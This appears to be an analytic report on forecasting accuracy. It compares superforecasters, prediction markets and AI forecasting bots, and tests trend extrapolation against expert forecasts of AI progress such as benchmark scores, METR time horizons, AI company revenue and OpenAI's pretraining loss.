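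Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) offers newer evidence that people can beat a market. The day before the November election, the superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races had a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices. These scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was undecided when the company published them. A Republican win there would raise both scores and widen the gap.

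The superforecasters' lead came mostly from four races in which they gave the winning Democrat a higher probability than the market did. Iowa alone, where they gave the Democrat 52% and Polymarket gave 43%, accounts for about two-fifths of the gap. One national swing toward the Democrats would help them in all four races, so the 16 races are much weaker evidence than 16 independent questions would be. The comparison included no AI system.

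### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. It chooses the bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, so the comparison does not favor bots that were lucky on the shared ones. In the spring contest, the professionals had three days to answer each question, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, but they could look up the market price of a similar question elsewhere.

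The head-to-head score for a question is

100 · ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it)

If the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%, the bots score −13 if it happens. If it doesn't, they score +41, because they gave that outcome 30% and the professionals gave it 20%. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the history.

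| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the outcome ÷ professionals' (geometric average) | Significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 0.91 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.99 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 1.00 | No |

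Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the bots closed nearly all of the gap with professional forecasters. Good Judgment's reply in July cited a Metaculus finding that professionals led every contest by a large margin, but the spring analysis, published in September, showed that this was no longer true.

The summer average of −0.26 has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 and a 95% interval from roughly −6.6 to +6.0. The result is consistent with a lead of about 6% for either side. The spring interval was narrower, from −4.9 to +2.4.

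In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, since all 274 together scored −12.1. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5, worse than the team of ten bots, so the bots needed some averaging to match the professionals.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. On 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that bots equal human forecasters. Alexander (2026) is more confident, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

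### Where models add to the price

Language models depend heavily on the market price when they have it. In its own runs, which lack the search tools that outside entrants have, ForecastBench gives models the same market questions with and without the price in the prompt. Without the price, the typical model does little better than always forecasting 50%. Adding the price raises the typical index by about 16 points, but the models' squared error is still about 20% higher than if they had copied the price.

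When the price is near 0% or 100%, a model can hardly improve on it. If the price is 97% and the best possible forecast is 95%, a perfect forecaster would gain only 0.0004 per question. If the price is 45% and the best possible forecast is 60%, the possible gain is 0.0225, more than 50 times as large. Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. The pattern was weaker but still present among the entries that matched or beat the price.

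Small experiments support this. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested models on markets about whether a company would mention a particular word on its earnings call. The models were given relevant documents, and combining their forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. Most of the improvement in calibration came when the price was mid-range. These markets suit a language model because much of the evidence is text that few traders are likely to read in full.

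On interest-rate decisions, models mostly restate the market price. The Financial Times tested an AI system against the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market-based trackers as a starting point, according to Good Judgment's summary. The superforecasters were more confident than the market that the Fed would cut rates in September 2025, and it did. But the market price already implied a probability above 90%, so their extra confidence reduced squared error by at most 0.01 for that meeting.

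In some of the top 30 entries on ForecastBench, between 40% and 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. This does not prove that those entries copied the price, because independent forecasters will often agree that a very unlikely event has a 1% chance. The outside entrants do not publish their prompts, so readers cannot check whether the prompts included market prices.

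Most dataset questions have no prediction market, so models have to find the information themselves. De Neufville describes an AI system that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, and estimates that such systems do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. This speed is a large advantage on questions about published data and probably explains why AI systems passed the superforecasters on those questions first.

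But superforecasters are a weak baseline for many of those questions. Good Judgment points out that nobody would hire them to predict a city's temperature next month, because weather models do that. A system that beats people who have little time for each question may still lose to weather models, exponential smoothing and similar methods, which are the relevant comparison.

Conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, also usually have no market price. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers there told Alexander that AI systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but would, they expected, improve gradually. They are working on a benchmark to measure it.

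## Progress in AI: trend lines and expert judgement

Language models now forecast elections and wars, but no learned model seems to have a scored record of forecasting AI progress. The comparison is therefore between trend lines, experts and skilled forecasters. Over the 18 months to October 2026, AI improved faster than nearly all experts and forecasters expected, and in several cases faster than its long-run trend. Extending a trend still usually beat a forecast of no change.

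### What people forecast

Forecasts of AI progress are mostly about benchmark scores, time horizons, pretraining loss and the revenue of AI companies. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. A time horizon, as defined by the research group METR, is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate (or, in a stricter version, 80%). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training.

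The three simple baselines assume no change, the same increase each year (a straight line), or multiplication by the same factor each year (constant growth). If a benchmark score rose from 2% to 4% last year, they forecast 4%, 6% and 8% for next year, respectively. Constant growth suits revenue and task length, but it eventually fails for percentages, because a score that starts at 2% and doubles every year would pass 100% in the sixth year. A forecaster can avoid this by applying constant growth to the odds, p/(1−p), which have no ceiling. Doubling the odds each year takes a score from 50% to 67% and then to 80%.

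These series are too short to train a neural network on. OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss has 13 points. A pretrained time-series model could extend such a series without further training, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

### The random walk with drift

The drift method extends the average past change from the latest value. For a quantity that grows or shrinks by a roughly constant percentage, the forecaster works with its logarithm, y, and assumes

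y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is random noise with variance s². With m past changes, the estimate of μ is [y(T) − y(T−m)]/m, and the forecast h years ahead is y(T) plus h times that estimate. Its error has two sources:

1. The noise of the next h years accumulates. Each year adds s², so the variance is h·s².
2. The estimate of μ is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is s²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in it by h, which multiplies the variance by h². This gives h²·s²/m.

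The first part depends on future noise and the second on past noise, so they are independent and their variances add up to

s²·(h + h²/m)

With five yearly changes and a three-year horizon, the expected squared forecast error is 3 + 9/5 = 4.8 times s², the variance of the yearly changes. At ten years it is 30 times s². Forecasters must also estimate s, and with only five changes, the average ratio of squared error to estimated variance is twice the ratio to the true variance.

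The no-change forecast avoids the second part of the error but misses the trend, so its expected squared error is h·s² + h²·μ². The drift forecast is therefore better when μ² is larger than s²/m, whatever the horizon. Put differently, m has to exceed (s/μ)². The table applies this rule to estimates from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*

| Product | Average yearly fall in log cost (μ) | Noise (s) | Years of data needed for drift to beat no change |
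|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Aluminum | 0.02 | 0.08 | about 16 |
| US corn | 0.02 | 0.17 | more than 70 |

Aluminum and corn became cheaper at similar rates, but corn prices fluctuate so much that a lifetime of data would hardly be enough to make the trend useful.

### The test on 66 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including computer memory and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each past date, they estimated the drift from the preceding five changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total.

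The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to correlation between changes in neighboring years, since a year of fast improvement tends to precede another. A model with a correlation of about 0.45 matched the errors well, but they chose that value to fit the errors. Estimates from the individual series average about 0.25, which yearly averaging of a random walk would produce by itself, as monthly averaging does for oil prices.

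Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes tested in detail, so rates of improvement were fairly stable. Forecasts that started from the latest value were also more accurate than those from a line fitted through the whole history, especially at short horizons.

Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies with some hindsight. They kept only those whose costs fell significantly over the full history, including the years they went on to forecast. This excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out, and would have done worse than these results suggest.

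The method also gives probabilities. From data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar modules would continue to get about 10% cheaper each year, with a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price. If the method did not allow for correlated changes, the same data would give only about a 1% chance.

### Why trends last longer in technology than in prices

Traders who expect wheat to cost more next year buy and store it now, which raises today's price. Nobody can buy next year's solar module or next year's AI model today, so everyone can expect an improvement without making it arrive sooner. A chip maker's share price, however, already reflects the expected improvement.

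The difference explains why the momentum rule did so badly on commodities. The rule is the drift method with m equal to h, so if a price has no drift, the formula gives an error variance of 2h·s², twice that of the no-change forecast. Commodity prices can have very little drift. The price of coal, for example, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years after inflation and, when Farmer and Lafond wrote, was about where it had been in 1890.

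A technology's trend, however, lasts only as long as causes such as new ideas and rising investment do. Storage and trade do not sustain it.

### How experts and forecasters scored

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which collects forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared LEAP's forecasts and several others with what happened. The table gives his main results, from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

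| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
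| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were well above the panel's average, so most of the panel missed by more. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. One possible reason is that superforecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which works well for most world events but poorly for a quantity that doubles several times in two years. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now.

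Todd finds company leaders slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. As of August 2026, only one of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had come true. The two findings are compatible because the ledger counts a prediction as wrong if the event misses its deadline, even by a few months. The ledger also selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, not all of which came from company leaders.

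*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described a rapid path to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February 2026 that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, after more data had come in. Revenue, however, grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

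This record is good evidence of the direction of the errors but weaker evidence of how often people make them. The outcomes in the table depend on the same few AI models, so one surprise affects nearly all of them. A set of k forecasts with an average correlation of ρ carries as much information as k/(1 + (k−1)·ρ) independent forecasts, so six forecasts with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Todd also chose which forecasts to review and did not score a trend line on the same questions, so the review doesn't settle whether the experts did worse than a simple baseline.

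### Task length and revenue against their trends

In January 2026, the best measured AI model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and continuing that trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast that January with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, because the recent pace looked faster.

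Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the five-hour model, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. The old trend would have put it below 7 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded in March that the January forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was still consistent with the old trend. Of the two simple forecasts, the trend was clearly closer to the measured horizon than no change was.

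Todd made a similar mistake by placing early forecasts halfway between the older trend and a faster one that began in 2024. The faster trend continued. Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories improve forecasts when the rate is stable. Old data make forecasts worse after a lasting change in the rate, but nobody can tell immediately whether a change will last.

Revenue also grew faster than it would have at a constant rate. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue in 2025 was 47% higher than a forecast extending 2024's growth rate would have given. Measured against the annualised rate for 2026, a forecast extending the average growth rate of the previous two years would have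 been too low by a factor of about two. A no-change forecast would have been too low by a factor of 4.7 for 2025 and 8 for 2026.

Part of this acceleration would have happened even if each company had kept growing at a constant rate. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 11 to 45, 222.5 and 1,429, so its annual growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold and then 6.4-fold. Extending the total at its past growth rate would therefore give too low a forecast. A forecaster who extends each company's trend separately avoids this error, although no company can grow tenfold a year for long.

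### The forecast date of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute extended a trend to estimate when AI systems would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, in early 2026, that the best AI entry trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 on the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Its score of 0.102, from October 2025, was 0.015 better than that of the best model a year earlier. At that rate, the gap would close in 0.017/0.015 ≈ 1.1 years.

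Their full calculation gave November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They expected parity on dataset questions in June and on market questions in August. The combined date can be later than both because different systems may lead on the two types of question.

In July 2026 the institute reported that parity was likely, four months before the central estimate. This is a good result for a linear extrapolation, but a 22-month interval is easy to hit. A statistical tie also tends to come before the scores are equal, because a test can't detect a small remaining gap. The superforecasters' score has stayed fixed since 2024, so the researchers had to forecast only one changing score.

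Extending the trend line predicted progress in AI better than some informed judgement did. In 2025, de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and suspected that they might be the wrong tool. By August 2026, de Neufville thought they were close to doing so. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

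Trends that held are easier to remember than trends that failed. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is famous because it held for decades. Fair tests use forecasts that somebody published before the outcome, as Bastani and colleagues and Cotra did.

### Measures that reach their limits

A trend can also end because the test runs out of hard questions. With FrontierMath at 94%, another year of progress can add at most six points, however much the models improve. METR's task set is similarly short of very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them, which is one reason the interval around its estimate for Opus 4.6 is so wide. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities are getting harder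 to measure.

A slowdown may also be real and hard to see in advance, because an S-curve starts out almost exactly like exponential growth. At a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still nine-tenths of the initial rate. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and interprets the recent gains as the effect of adding reasoning abilities to existing language models. The paper acknowledges that the data alone cannot rule out either an S-curve or exponential growth. It also fits the curve to all the data, leaving none to test its forecasts.

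People can draw wrong conclusions from a benchmark trend even when the trend holds. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap widened between June and October because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolation.

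The comparison sets software benchmark tasks against messier internal work, so some gap is unsurprising and doesn't show that the benchmark trend was wrong. But forecasting how much work AI will do requires a trend in real work, and so far these records cover only months.

### Telling a break from a faster trend

Changes in trend are easier to identify in hindsight than to forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests trend lines on AI progress out of sample. It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; a mathematics index; and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, scored its forecasts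 over the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

On the first three measures, the best method fitted one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test could not establish a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have put less effort into improving performance under such conditions.

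The two-line method benefits from hindsight, because the tests on METR's data start in January 2024, when forecasters had no reason to fit a separate line to reasoning models. The three measures that sped up overlap, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. Epoch AI's index of 59 benchmarks includes METR's time horizons and several of the tests in the mathematics index. None of the eight curves was an S-curve.

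A break in an industry-wide trend can come from one company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments by a pseudonymous writer, separates the ECI by company. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then led the field. The two speed-ups could reflect a single improvement in method that reached the companies at different times, whereas a forecaster who read them as two doublings of one trend would expect another soon.

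### The fall in training loss

The sharpest recent break from trend is in pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record and proposed the measure as a shared basis for safety limits (Pachocki, November 2026). Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

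Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the loss of models since GPT-3.5 on code that OpenAI had held out of training. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, these rates correspond to perplexity falling by about 2% and 14% a year.

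A forecaster who extended the old line from February would have expected a fall of 0.022 over the following year, but the actual rate was 0.156 a year. The error of 0.134 is only 14% smaller than that of a no-change forecast, even though the old line had been accurate for years before the rate changed. The new line might fail in the same way, and it rests on less than a year of data.

Some doubts concern the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the held-out data set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Its author thinks this is possible but unlikely. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into units called tokens. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so if the company did not correct for the change, the early progress looks slower than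 it was and the ratio of 7.1 is too high. But the change came long before 2026, so it cannot explain the steeper line.

Another explanation is that the data are right but the pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and used computing power it had been unable to exploit. If so, much of the fall is catch-up, and the rate should drop once the backlog is gone. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but calls it the hypothesis to beat. The dates fit, since the break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as the result of two years of research.

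The loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came almost three years apart and benchmark scores rose a great deal in between. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan still finds it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

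The break in the loss trend does not show up clearly in the combined benchmark scores. METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Its hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a model with a much lower loss may gain less than others from writing more before it answers. METR's note had less review than its usual reports.
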